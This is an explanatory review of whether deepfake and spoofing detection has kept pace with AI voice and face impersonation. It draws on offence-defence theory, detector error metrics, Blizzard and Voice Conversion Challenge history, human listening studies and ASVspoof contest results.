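# Has detection kept pace with AI impersonation? Benchmarks, fraud records and attack costs from 2005 to 2026

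## What does it mean for detection to keep pace with impersonation?

AI-enabled impersonation is the use of artificial speech, faces or video to pass as a particular real person. Fake speech usually comes from text-to-speech, which turns written words into a voice, or from voice conversion, which makes one person's recorded speech sound like someone else. Fraudsters may use fake speech to get through a bank's telephone security, or to order a payment in a chief executive's voice. The main technical defence is a detector, a program that scores a recording, image or video as genuine or fake. Engineers have been improving both generators and detectors for years, and whether detection has kept pace depends largely on what is measured. A detector can get better at sorting a fixed collection of recordings while fraud grows, and a company without a detector can stop a fake caller by asking something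 only the real person would know.

### Machines and people as targets

An impersonator has to either get past an automated identity check or deceive a person. For voices, the automated check is speaker verification, software that compares a caller's speech with an earlier recording of the customer and decides whether the two match. Spoofing means presenting a fake voice or face to an automated check. A deepfake is synthetic or altered audio, image or video of a person, usually made to deceive. The word probably comes from a Reddit user who shared face-swapped videos in 2017 under the name "deepfakes", according to *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026). *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2025) calls defensive work anti-spoofing when the target is an automated system and deepfake detection when the target is a human listener.

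Anti-spoofing came first. King recounts that earlier speech synthesisers and the speaker-verification systems of the same period happened to use very similar statistical models of voices. Synthetic speech could therefore fool the verification systems even when its quality was poor by modern standards. Researchers developed detectors, called countermeasures, to protect these systems, and a series of public contests named ASVspoof has compared them since 2015. As synthetic speech became good enough to mislead listeners, the field expanded to include deepfakes, and King describes today's countermeasures as essentially deepfake detectors.

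The same program can thus do both jobs, but it is used differently in each. In an automated check, every sample passes through the detector, and a bad score can end the attempt. When the target is a person on a call, someone must have set up a detector beforehand, the warning must arrive before the person acts, and the person must heed it. Ho and colleagues argue that even perfect recognition of synthetic media would not guarantee that a deception fails, and they describe cases where the defence did not depend on analysing the sound or the picture. A caller impersonating a Ferrari executive failed because the recipient asked a question only the real man could answer. In Japan in 2026, a suspected deepfake job applicant withdrew when the employer required attendance in person.

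### The offence-defence balance

Students of war have long compared the effort of attacking with the effort of defending, originally for armies trying to take territory. They call the comparison the offence-defence balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, gave the idea a general form and used it to think about artificial intelligence. Let A be what the attacker invests, D what the defender invests and S the attacker's success. A function F then gives the success the attacker can expect from any pair of investments:

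E[S] = F(A, D)

An older definition, which they quote, puts the balance at 3:1 if a state must spend $3 million to overcome a defender who has spent $1 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe turn the fraction over and let it vary with the defender's spending. They fix some level of expected success and define

ratio-for-success = D / (the smallest A that achieves that success)

so that a larger number means an easier attack. Success can be a matter of degree, such as the expected number of fraudulent transfers.

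Whether detection has kept pace can depend on whether we measure the protection it gives or what that protection costs. Suppose a bank spends $1 million a year on voice security, and a fraudster must spend $10,000 to expect one successful theft. The ratio of the bank's spending to the fraudster's is 100. A better voice generator then halves the fraudster's cost to $5,000, which raises the ratio to 200. If the bank doubles its budget and so pushes the fraudster's cost back up to $10,000, the ratio stays at 200. Fakes get through no more easily than before, but the same protection costs the bank twice as much. Both measures matter for the evidence on impersonation.

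Garfinkel and Dafoe also argue that an offense-defense balance applies only to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. A fraudster may therefore gain ground against a bank's speaker-verification system while losing it against a customer at home, or the reverse.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's main result is that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the growth favours offence at first and defence later. In their model of a search for software flaws, the two sides tend to find different flaws when effort is low, and the attacker exploits those the defender missed. When effort is high, the defender finds nearly all of them. This holds only if the defender can eventually cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks that manipulate people, such as phishing, to future research, so whether impersonation follows the pattern is an open question. There is some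 reason to doubt that detectors will, since King expects people to keep inventing entirely new forms of deepfake, which would keep adding routes. A rule that staff must call back on a known number looks more promising here, because it works the same way whichever generator made the voice.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations with weak computer security, points out that the favourable long-run result assumes defenders spend the money. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives deepfake disinformation as an example of offence being easier than defence because the tools are accessible, but that is evidence only about the attacker's costs. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that writers have used "offence-defence balance" to refer to stability, damage, difficulty and much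 else, and doubts that it is very useful to ask which side the balance favours. It is easier to answer which way the balance is shifting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a shift toward offence to mean that harms become more likely or more damaging, and a shift toward defence to mean that they become rarer and milder.

### How a detector goes wrong

A detector can err by passing a fake as genuine (false acceptance) or by flagging a genuine sample as fake (false rejection). The ASVspoof papers treat genuine speech as the target, so their "miss" is a rejected genuine recording and their "false alarm" is an accepted fake. In work on images and video, the target is usually the fake, so the two terms swap meanings.

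Suppose a detector gives ten recordings suspicion scores from 0 to 100. The five genuine recordings score 5, 12, 30, 41 and 74, and the five fakes score 22, 58, 66, 85 and 93. The operator must choose a threshold and flag every recording above it.

| Threshold | Genuine recordings flagged | Fakes passed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 50 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 80 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

At a threshold of 50, the false acceptance and false rejection rates are both 20%. This shared value is called the equal error rate (EER). A lower EER is better, and guessing would give an EER of 50%.

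The other common summary, AUC ("area under the curve"), doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine sample. The ten recordings make 25 pairs of one fake and one genuine sample. The fake scoring 22 scores higher than two of the genuine recordings, those scoring 58 and 66 score higher than four each, and those scoring 85 and 93 score higher than all five. The fake therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

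Neither number shows how a detector performs at the threshold an operator would choose. An operator who could tolerate no false rejections would have to set the threshold near 80, and would then catch only two fakes in five. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) makes the same point about content moderation, where a detector with a strong AUC can be unusable once the operator sets a cautious threshold. Its solution is to report the share of fakes caught when only 1% of genuine samples raise an alarm.

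Another weakness of the EER is that finding the threshold where the two error rates are equal requires knowing which samples are fake. The ASVspoof organisers dropped it as their main measure for the latest contest. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) explain in *ASVspoof 5* that a real operator must fix the threshold in advance and that the two errors are rarely equally serious. A detector is well calibrated if its scores support good decisions at a threshold fixed beforehand, and a detector can rank samples very well and still be badly calibrated.

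### When fakes are rare

The usefulness of an alarm depends as much on the base rate, the share of samples that are fake, as on the quality of the detector. Suppose a company screens a million calls, 100 of them fake, with a detector that errs on 2.59% of fakes and 2.59% of genuine calls. The first *ASVspoof 5* paper (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) reported that equal error rate (EER) for the best entry in the contest.

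The detector catches about 97 of the 100 fakes. It also flags 2.59% of the 999,900 genuine calls, or about 25,900. About 97 of the roughly 26,000 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 267.

Even if the detector caught all 100 fakes, the share of alarms that were correct would rise only to 1 in 260. For half the alarms to be correct, false rejections would have to fall to roughly 1 in 10,000 genuine calls, less than 1/250 of the rate in the example. The example also assumes that the operator has found the ideal threshold, which favours the detector. At the threshold the organisers had set in advance, the entry with the 2.59% EER accepted every recording, fake or genuine. Its scores were on the wrong scale, which simple rescaling largely fixes.

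*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of detection and related methods, gives the general formula. With π for the base rate, TPR for the share of fakes caught and FPR for the share of genuine samples flagged,

share of alarms that are right = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Ho and colleagues consider a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of legitimate interactions proceed. When 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of the interactions it stops are attacks. That share falls to 8.3% when attacks make up 0.1% of interactions and to 0.9% when they make up 0.01%, although the detector's AUC stays the same.

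Stefan Axelsson made the same argument in 2000 about software that detects intruders in computer networks, according to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022). *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) suggested that deepfakes might make up fewer than one in a million videos in realistic collections, in which case even an extremely accurate model would raise more false alarms than true ones.

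The rate of 100 fake calls in a million is an assumption, and operators seldom know their own base rate precisely. The ASVspoof contest assumed that 5% of samples were fake, and at that rate about two in three of the detector's alarms would be correct. Operators can also raise the base rate by concentrating checks on high-value decisions, as Ho and colleagues recommend. If all 100 fake callers want a large transfer, and only 10,000 of the million calls ask for one, then screening those calls alone produces about 256 false alarms, and more than a quarter of all alarms are correct. Operators can tolerate more false alarms when each one leads to a callback before a large payment than when it cuts off a genuine customer.

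### Benchmarks, losses and costs

Evidence on whether detection has kept pace comes mainly from benchmark error, fraud losses and attack costs. Each relates to a different part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's function.

Benchmark error is the error rate of detectors on a shared collection of genuine and fake samples. It is the most carefully controlled evidence available, since every detector is tested on the same recordings and the organisers know which are fake. It provides some evidence about F, namely how often a fake of a given kind gets past a given detector. But the collection is fixed while generators change, and its mix of fakes and genuine samples may not match the mix on a telephone line. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* warns that a clean result does not prove a sample is authentic, because the sample may come from a generator the detector has never met. Benchmarks also measure only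 the detector's verdict, not what happens afterwards. Ho and colleagues propose instead measuring the share of attacks that fail before the victim complies and the share of legitimate interactions that go through undisturbed, then comparing the results with a group that has no defence. They have not yet built this benchmark.

Fraud losses come closer to measuring S, the attacker's success, but they reflect every obstacle a fraudster faces, including callbacks and suspicious employees, so they are a poor guide to how well detectors work. Loss records are also incomplete, because a victim may never learn that the voice was synthetic or may not report the theft, and a failed attempt leaves no loss to record. Incident counts are also hard to interpret. The roughly 40-fold rise in deepfake-enabled fraud between 2022 and 2024 that Ho and colleagues cite comes from reports by Sum and Substance,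 a firm that sells identity checks. A vendor's count can rise because there is more fraud, because the firm has more customers, or because its detector has improved.

Attack cost, A, is the amount an impersonator must spend, which limits how many people can attempt an attack and how often. The price of a voice-cloning service is easy to find, but it is only part of A. The fraudster must also research the victim, make the calls, collect the money and pay for failed attempts. Even a complete figure for A would not be enough to compare attackers with defenders. That also requires D, the defender's spending, which benchmarks, loss records and attack prices all leave out.

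Benchmark results, fraud records and attack costs can also move in different directions without contradiction. A detector with a false acceptance rate of 2.59% lets through two or three fakes in 100 attempts. If cheaper tools raise the number of attempts to 100,000, a detector with half that error rate lets through almost 1,300.

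## How good have synthetic voices and faces become since 2005?

The longest public record of progress in synthetic speech comes from the Blizzard Challenge, a contest that began with six teams in 2005 and has run in most years since. The organisers give every team the same recordings of a speaker to build a synthetic voice from. Listeners then rate how natural the samples sound, usually on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing that some are real recordings. King, who has led the contest since 2007, traces its results through several changes of method, each of which also changed how much of a person's speech an imitator needed.

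### Spliced recordings and statistical voices

In the early Blizzard contests, the most natural speech came from unit selection. A unit-selection system stores hours of one person's speech in small pieces, then builds a new sentence by splicing together pieces that fit the sentence and join smoothly. The result sounds fairly natural because it is made of real speech, but it can only sound like the person recorded. King says these systems usually need a few tens of hours from a single speaker. The Blizzard organisers supplied 8 hours in 2007, 15 in 2008 and 17 in 2011. Unit selection also generally needed studio recordings made for the purpose, so it was of little use for imitating someone who had not agreed to take part.

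The main alternative to unit selection was statistical synthesis, which stores a description of the voice instead of recordings. The description was usually a hidden Markov model, a chain of states that each hold the average and spread of the acoustic features for a short stretch of sound. The system steps through the states to produce features, and a program called a vocoder turns them into sound. For about a decade, these voices were often the easiest to understand, but unit selection sounded more natural. The vocoders of the time could not rebuild speech perfectly even from a real recording, and averaging over many examples muffled the sound and flattened the intonation.

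Statistical voices had an advantage for impersonation because engineers could train a model on other people's speech and then shift its averages towards a new person, often with only a small amount of that person's speech. They could also train on recordings made for other purposes, such as audiobooks.

### Why poor-sounding speech fooled machines

The resemblance between these synthesisers and the speaker-verification systems of the time explains how such speech could pass an automated check. The verification systems used Gaussian mixture models, sets of overlapping bell curves that record which acoustic features a person tends to produce and how much they vary. In the standard design, the system compares two probabilities for the features X of an incoming call:

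score = log p(X | the customer) − log p(X | speakers in general)

The verification system accepts the caller if the score is above a threshold. If the caller is a statistical synthesiser adapted to the customer's voice, it generates features from its own bell curves for that voice. These features fall where the customer's would in the verification system's model, so the formula's first term is high. The formula doesn't measure the buzzing or flat intonation that would make a human listener suspicious. King reports that converted speech fooled the systems for the same reason.

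An improvement that makes a synthetic voice sound much more natural to listeners may do little to help it fool a bank's software, so naturalness ratings are a poor guide to the risk for automated checks.

### Neural networks

The vocoder stopped being the weak point after 2016, when Google introduced WaveNet, a neural network that generates the sound wave directly. WaveNet was at first far too slow for commercial use, but it led to faster neural vocoders, which learn from recordings how to turn a spectrogram, a chart of the energy at each pitch over time, into realistic sound. In the 2017 Blizzard Challenge, a system that spliced recordings still came first for naturalness, but an entry with a WaveNet-based vocoder ranked close behind. By 2020 every entry was neural, and four were as intelligible as recorded speech. Naturalness took longer to match recorded speech, and in 2019 speech experts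 rated one Chinese system as natural as a real recording, but other groups of listeners did not.

Voice conversion improved over the same years. In the Voice Conversion Challenge, teams received recordings of source and target speakers, and listeners judged whether a converted sample and a real recording of the target came from the same person. *Voice Conversion Challenge 2020* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the results of all three editions.

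| Year | Speech supplied from each target | Best system: samples judged to be the target | Best system: naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 162 sentences | about 70% | 3.0, far below real speech |
| 2018 | 80 sentences | about 80% | 4.1, still below real speech |
| 2020 | 70 sentences, about 5 minutes | over 90% | still below real speech |

In the 2016 Voice Conversion Challenge, both speakers had to read the same sentences so that a program could learn how one voice maps onto the other. An impersonator can rarely get a victim to read a script. *The Voice Conversion Challenge 2018* (Lorenzo-Trueba, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2018) added a task without matching sentences, and the best system did about as well on it as on the original task. By 2020, listeners matched speech from eight systems to the target speaker as readily, within statistical error, as they matched the target's real recordings.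 Zhao and colleagues also set a task in which the target spoke only Finnish, German or Mandarin and the output had to be in English. Scores were lower, but the best systems still exceeded 70% for similarity, according to *The Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2023* (2023).

### Why scores from different years do not compare

The rise from 3.0 to 4.1 between 2016 and 2018 does not reliably measure progress, because listeners judge each sample partly against the others in the same session and tend to spread their ratings over the whole scale. A system that scores 4 among weak competitors may score 3 among strong ones, even if its output is the same. King advises readers to ignore any comparison of scores from separate listening tests.

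The remedy is to play old and new systems to the same listeners. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) compared leading systems from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge with modern ones in a controlled test. Zhao and colleagues included the 2018 winning method as a baseline in 2020. Two of the new systems were significantly more natural than the old winner, and eight were significantly closer to the target's voice. That comparison is much better evidence of progress than the difference between the scores in the table.

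### Cloning from a few seconds

The next systems generate speech much as a chatbot generates text. An audio codec, a program that compresses sound, turns a recording into a sequence of discrete tokens, and a model repeatedly predicts the next token. If the sequence begins with a few seconds of someone's voice, the model continues in that voice. Researchers call this zero-shot cloning because the model needs no further training on the new person. King's main example is VALL-E, which uses a three-second sample.

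VALL-E needs only three seconds of speech from the target, but it also learned from about 50,000 hours of other people's speech. Since 2005, the total amount of speech used to build a system has grown enormously, while the amount needed from the person it imitates has fallen from hours to seconds. The developer has to gather the large collection only once to build a system that can imitate almost anyone. Keeping long recordings of oneself off the internet once gave some protection against cloning, but it now gives very little.

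A sample this short does not capture everything about a speaker. King found that VALL-E could not reproduce Scottish accents, and thinks the model probably draws on similar voices in its training data. Someone who knows the target well might notice a missing accent or habit of speech. King also rejects the claim that VALL-E's successor, VALL-E 2, was the first system to reach "human parity", because its developers relied on scores from different listening tests. But King still considers current synthetic speech natural enough to deceive listeners, and sees this as a step change after decades of gradual improvement.

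Voice conversion has also become fast enough for live conversation. King cites research systems with reported delays of 50 and 71 milliseconds. This speed limits their quality, because a live system has to convert each sound before it receives much of what follows.

### Faces

The face-swapping programs behind the first deepfakes used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. One network learns to compress pictures of two people, and a separate network for each person learns to rebuild that person's pictures. If the program compresses a frame of the first person and rebuilds it with the second person's network, the second person's face appears with the first person's expression. According to *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026), models built for one person need pictures with varied poses, expressions and lighting, and tend to fail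 at angles missing from those pictures.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) made synthetic faces sharper. A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. Diffusion models, which came later, learn to remove noise from an image step by step, and can then turn pure noise into a new image. Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, argue that diffusion leaves fewer telltale flaws because its output is statistically closer to real footage.

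Face systems, like voice systems, came to need less material from the target. Hasan and colleagues list a 2021 system that animates a face from a single photograph. In 2016, the research system Face2Face could transfer one person's expressions to a video of another in real time. VASA-1, from 2024, generates a talking face in real time from recorded speech, with control over gaze and emotion. Other current models create whole scenes from a written description, which Gazis and colleagues see as a move from tampering with evidence to fabricating events. The main difficulty in video is consistency over time. The face or lighting can shift slightly between frames even when each frame looks convincing.

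### Can people tell?

People are usually only slightly better than chance at recognising fakes. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 56 studies with 86,155 participants, which found an average accuracy of 55.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was highest for audio, at 62%.

Some experiments on speech found higher figures. In a large online study by Mai and colleagues in 2023, listeners identified about 73% of fakes, with no difference between English and Mandarin. Hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) contrasts this with a 2025 study by Barrington and colleagues, which used clones made with a commercial service. Listeners in that study correctly judged whether a voice was artificial only about 60% of the time, and they took a clone and the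 real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time.

An impersonator needs a voice that passes for one particular person, so the matching result is the more relevant of the two. *VIPBench* (2026) had 1,290 listeners score pairs of recordings for sounding like one person. A real recording paired with a clone of the same speaker scored 0.59, compared with 0.69 for two real recordings of one speaker and 0.26 for recordings of two different speakers. The clones covered about three-quarters of the distance between a stranger's voice and the speaker's own. The 0.69 also shows that people are uncertain about unfamiliar voices even when nothing is fake, though a relative or close colleague may well do better.

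The best evidence of change comes from Müller and Choong, who repeated a 2021 listening game with newer fakes. Players heard one clip at a time, guessed whether it was real or fake, and then learned the answer. On average, half the clips were fake. The first study had 472 players and 13 speech generators, and the second had 1,768 players and 138 generators.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes correctly identified | 72.9% | 71.2% |
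| Genuine recordings correctly identified | 72.7% | 64.1% |

Müller and Choong conclude that people have not become worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech but have come to distrust real speech. The figures only partly support this. Listeners in the second study doubted more genuine recordings but also caught slightly fewer fakes, whereas greater suspicion alone would have made them catch more. They were therefore also worse at telling the two apart. A standard measure of that ability, the distance between genuine and fake clips in standard deviations, falls from about 1.2 to 0.9 on these figures. Some of the fall may be due to the material, since two of the three sources of genuine recordings in the second study did not exist when the first took place.

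Although the average for fakes was stable, detection also differed widely between generators. Players caught 75.4% of fakes from an older family of neural systems, but 65.9% from systems of VALL-E's type and 61.3% from commercial services. Commercial voices, the easiest for a fraudster to obtain, were thus among the hardest to recognise as fake. Practice raised accuracy slightly, from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after fifteen.

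In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), participants who heard the opening lines of scam calls told synthetic voices from human ones with 37.5% accuracy, which is worse than guessing. The study had only 22 participants and 16 clips, and the synthetic voices did not imitate anyone in particular, so the exact figure means little. The result does suggest that hesitations and emotion, which participants took as signs of a human speaker, are no longer reliable clues.

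For video, Hasan and colleagues showed 271 people silent five-second clips and asked how likely each was to be computer-generated. The ratings separated real from fake very well, with an AUC of 0.93. But this figure is based on each clip's average rating from about 17 viewers, which cancels out many individual mistakes, and someone on a video call has only their own impression. Even with averaging, viewers identified only 47.5% of the fakes from the most recent group of generators. They found those fakes more suspicious than real clips, but often not enough to call them fake.

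Participants in all these experiments knew that some samples might be fake and had nothing else to focus on. A person who answers an urgent call from a supposed relative gets no such warning, so accuracy in practice is probably lower. But that person can ask questions, which the experiments did not allow.

### Holding a conversation

A convincing voice is of limited use unless the impersonator can also answer questions and talk the victim into acting, which until recently required a human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems are more persuasive than people, in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants stated a view on a British policy question, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then stated their view again. AI moved opinions 8.2 percentage points further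 than ordinary people did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare.

In the experiment closest to fraud, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity after a conversation. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and AI raised it by about 21 pence. Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

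These results may not apply directly to telephone fraud, because the AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A phone call would impose much the same limit, since speaking 294 words takes about two minutes. Still, most fraudsters could not match a coached champion debater, as the AI did, and software can hold many conversations at once.

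The effects on opinion had mostly faded at follow-up five to ten months later, and the effect on giving was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading matters for political campaigns but hardly at all for a fraudster, who needs the victim to comply only once. The persuaders in these experiments were also strangers to the participants. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective, and an impersonator pretends to have such a relationship with the victim.

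## What have ten years of contests in detecting fake speech shown?

ASVspoof, which has had five editions since 2015, is the nearest counterpart to the Blizzard Challenge for detectors. The organisers give every team recordings labelled genuine or fake to build detectors with. Each team then scores every recording in a larger set released without labels. Since 2019, most of the generators used to make the unlabelled fakes have been absent from the labelled set, so a detector that has only learned the quirks of a few generators scores worse.

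The first edition, in 2015, dealt with synthetic and converted speech. The second, in 2017, dealt with replay, in which an impostor plays a recording of the real person to the microphone, and the 2019 edition covered both. The table gives the lowest equal error rate (EER) in each task. The figures for 2015 and 2017 are rounded from those usually quoted. The rest come from the organisers' reports: *ASVspoof 2019* (Todisco, Wang and colleagues, 2019), *ASVspoof 2021* (Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) and the report on ASVspoof 5 (Wang and colleagues).

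| Edition and task | Fakes | Recording conditions | Lowest EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Synthetic and converted speech | Clean | about 1.2% |
| 2017 | Replayed speech | Varied rooms and devices | about 6.7% |
| 2019, synthetic speech | 13 generators, 11 of them unseen | Clean | 0.22% |
| 2019, replay | Simulated replays | Simulated rooms | 0.39% |
| 2021, telephone | The same 13 generators | Real telephone systems | 1.32% |
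| 2021, replay | Real replays | Nine real rooms | 24.25% |
| 2021, deepfake | More than 100 generators | Compressed, as on social media | 15.64% |
| ASVspoof 5 (2024), closed | 16 attacks, all unseen | Volunteers' own equipment | 8.61% |
| ASVspoof 5 (2024), open | The same 16 attacks | Volunteers' own equipment | 2.59% |

Sixty-three teams took part in ASVspoof 2019, 54 in ASVspoof 2021 and 53 in ASVspoof 5. Nearly all the leading entries in these three contests were ensembles, which combine the scores of several detectors, and most of the detectors were neural networks.

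### Why the error rates do not form a trend

The last column does not show that detectors improved until 2019 and then got worse, because the contests differed in their attacks, scoring and recordings. The 2017 contest tested replayed speech, which leaves different traces from synthetic speech, so its result is hard to compare with those before and after it. The 2015 figure averages separate error rates for each attack, which in effect allows a different threshold for each, while the later figures apply one threshold to all attacks together. Most earlier editions used studio recordings of about 100 people, whereas ASVspoof 5 used recordings of nearly 2,000 volunteers reading audiobooks at home.

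The two most similar rows are the 2019 task and the 2021 telephone task, which used the same speakers and the same 13 generators. In 2021, however, the organisers sent the recordings through real telephone systems, and the teams could train only on clean speech. The rise from 0.22% to 1.32% therefore reflects the telephone line and the change of entrants, so even these rows do not measure progress in fakes.

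The replay results from 2019 and 2021 are further apart. The best EER was 0.39% in 2019 and 24.25% in 2021, when entrants had to train on simulated replays and then detect real ones. The organisers also hid some new simulated replays in the 2021 test data to see whether simulation could stand in for real rooms. *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the leading entries did even worse on those, and that four of the top ten were almost useless. The 2019 result seems to have been specific to one simulation.

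The organisers used the same neural network, RawNet2, as a reference detector in both ASVspoof 2021 and ASVspoof 5, so its results show how the tests changed. They trained it on the data that contestants were allowed to use. Its equal error rate (EER) was 9.50% on the 2021 telephone task, 22.38% on the 2021 deepfake task and 36.04% on ASVspoof 5.

Comparing results on the same test shows how the detectors changed. Liu and colleagues list results that other researchers published on the 2021 data after the contest. In the best of these, the EER fell from 15.64% to 2.85% on the deepfake task and from 1.32% to 0.82% on the telephone task. Those researchers used models trained on outside speech, which the contest rules had forbidden, and could learn from the contest's outcome. Still, the fivefold fall on the same deepfake recordings within about a year is better evidence of progress than anything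 in the table.

### Synthetic speech in 2019

The 2019 contest tested whether detection had kept pace with speech synthesis, which by then included neural systems such as WaveNet. Todisco and colleagues concluded that the newest methods did more damage to speaker verification, but that detectors combining several classifiers could still catch them.

The winner's EER of 0.22% was exceptional. The runner-up's was 1.86%, very few entries got below 5%, and many fell between 5% and 10%. The winning team's best single detector also did much worse than the team's ensemble. A bank buying an ordinary detector in 2019 had no reason to expect an error rate near 0.22%.

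The fakes that best deceived the speaker-verification system were not always the hardest to detect. Without any fakes, the organisers' verification system had an EER of 2.48%. One voice-conversion method raised this only to 3.92%, the least of any attack in the contest, yet it was the hardest to detect. A different generator raised the EER to almost 65%, worse than guessing, but was among the easiest to detect. Some of the training data came from that second generator, which must have helped the detectors.

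This is why the organisers stopped ranking entries by EER alone. From 2019 they used a weighted total of the errors made when the detector and the verification system work together, so that missing a fake counts for more if the fake would also have passed the voice check. A detector with a mediocre EER can still stop most of the fakes that would pass that check, and one with a good EER can miss many of them.

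A later analysis, *ASVspoof 2019* (Nautsch, Wang and colleagues, 2021), found that a few specific attacks dominated the results. Any pooled error rate is therefore a limited guide to fraud, because the organisers decide how many samples each generator contributes, and fraudsters may use a different mixture.

### Silence as a clue

For six weeks before the final test in 2021, teams could try their detectors on a small part of the data up to three times a day. On the deepfake task, the best EER fell from 11.6% to 0.10% during this period. In the final test, which used the remaining data and allowed only one attempt, no team got below 15%. Yamagishi and colleagues attributed the gap to overfitting to the data that teams had practised on.

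The final test contained material from the Voice Conversion Challenges of 2018 and 2020, including the entrants' converted speech and real recordings of the speakers. Liu and colleagues found that the main problem, more than the unfamiliar fakes, was the unfamiliar genuine recordings, which the detectors consistently scored as more suspicious. The table shows the EER for different sets of genuine recordings, each compared with all the fakes.

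| Source of the genuine recordings | Winning detector | Share of silence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training data | 0.55% | 10.36% |
| Voice Conversion Challenge 2018 | 23.39% | 44.17% |
| Voice Conversion Challenge 2020 | 16.98% | 51.14% |
| All three | 15.63% | 37.59% |

For the last column, Liu and colleagues scored each uncompressed recording only by the fraction of it that contained no speech. This crude measure had an EER of about 10% on genuine recordings from the familiar collection, better than many detectors of earlier years, but it was close to chance on the newer recordings.

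The way the collection was made explains this. Its genuine recordings have long pauses at the beginning and end. Voice conversion preserves the original speaker's pauses, but the text-to-speech systems left them out, so a long pause suggested a genuine recording. Pause length does not show whether the voice itself is synthetic, and the clue fails when genuine speakers pause differently.

The organisers had suspected something like this and, without telling the teams, had included recordings with the silent stretches cut out by a program. The top ten entries did substantially worse on these, especially when the fakes came from text-to-speech. The winning entry can't have relied on silence alone, since its EER on the familiar collection was about a twentieth of the EER achieved using only silence. Liu and colleagues also accept that the content of a pause, such as room noise, can be legitimate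 evidence, but they object to using its length.

The 2017 data reportedly had a similar flaw. Stretches of digital silence, in which every sample is exactly zero, helped detectors tell genuine recordings from replays, and the organisers later issued a second version. The 6.7% figure may therefore overstate how well the 2017 detectors recognised replay itself.

As a precaution, the ASVspoof 5 organisers removed the silence at the start and end of every test recording. *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026) reuses the 2021 recordings without silence as a harder test. But there may be other shortcuts, and this one was found only because the organisers had planned for it.

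### Foundation models in ASVspoof 5

ASVspoof 5 had two sets of rules. In the closed condition, teams could train only on speech the organisers supplied, as in all earlier editions. In the open condition, they could also use outside data and foundation models, which are large networks that have learned general patterns of speech from huge amounts of unlabelled, mostly genuine recordings. A team then trains such a model further to tell genuine speech from fakes. The organisers banned any model whose training data included speakers or recordings from the test.

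The best closed entry combined three detectors and had an equal error rate (EER) of 8.61%. The best open entry combined six, built on the foundation model wav2vec 2.0, and reached 2.59%. The stronger of the two reference detectors, which had performed well on earlier ASVspoof data, had an EER of 29.12%.

Different teams built the two winners, so comparing them is not quite fair. The results that Wang and colleagues published allow a better comparison, because nine named teams entered both conditions and added a foundation model in the open one. All nine reduced their EER, by factors of 2.2 to 7.7.

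| Team | Closed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| T45 | 14.33% | 2.59% |
| T27 | 26.17% | 3.42% |
| T23 | 20.13% | 4.16% |
| T13 | 14.75% | 4.50% |
| T06 | 28.41% | 5.02% |
| T35 | 23.42% | 5.93% |
| T19 | 24.59% | 6.06% |
| T46 | 20.45% | 9.36% |
| T41 | 26.28% | 10.45% |

Two other teams entered both conditions without a foundation model, and their error rates did not change. Some of the nine teams may also have trained on more varied fakes in the open condition, so the foundation model may not account for the whole gain, but such a consistent improvement is hard to explain without it. A plausible reason for the gain is that a model trained on a wide variety of real voices and microphones is less likely to misclassify an unfamiliar genuine recording as fake, which was the main failure in 2021.

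The gain depends on speech that anyone can download, which the makers of generators also use. Wang and colleagues expect attackers and defenders to optimise their systems on the same data. They also warn that the leading detectors now have very similar designs, and that progress comes mainly from better data and ways of combining detectors. The same open entries did much worse on other collections of recordings.

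A second track tested the situation a bank faces, in which software must accept the customer and reject both other people and fakes. The organisers gave each entry a score that weighted all three kinds of error, where lower is better. Their own speaker-verification system scored 0.687 without a detector. Adding one of the reference detectors, an older one, lowered this only to 0.681, but the best closed entry reached 0.281 and the best open entry 0.076. The leading teams put most of their effort into detection, combining up to 12 detectors with one or two verification systems. At least in this test, adding a detector greatly improved a voice check only when the detector was up to date.

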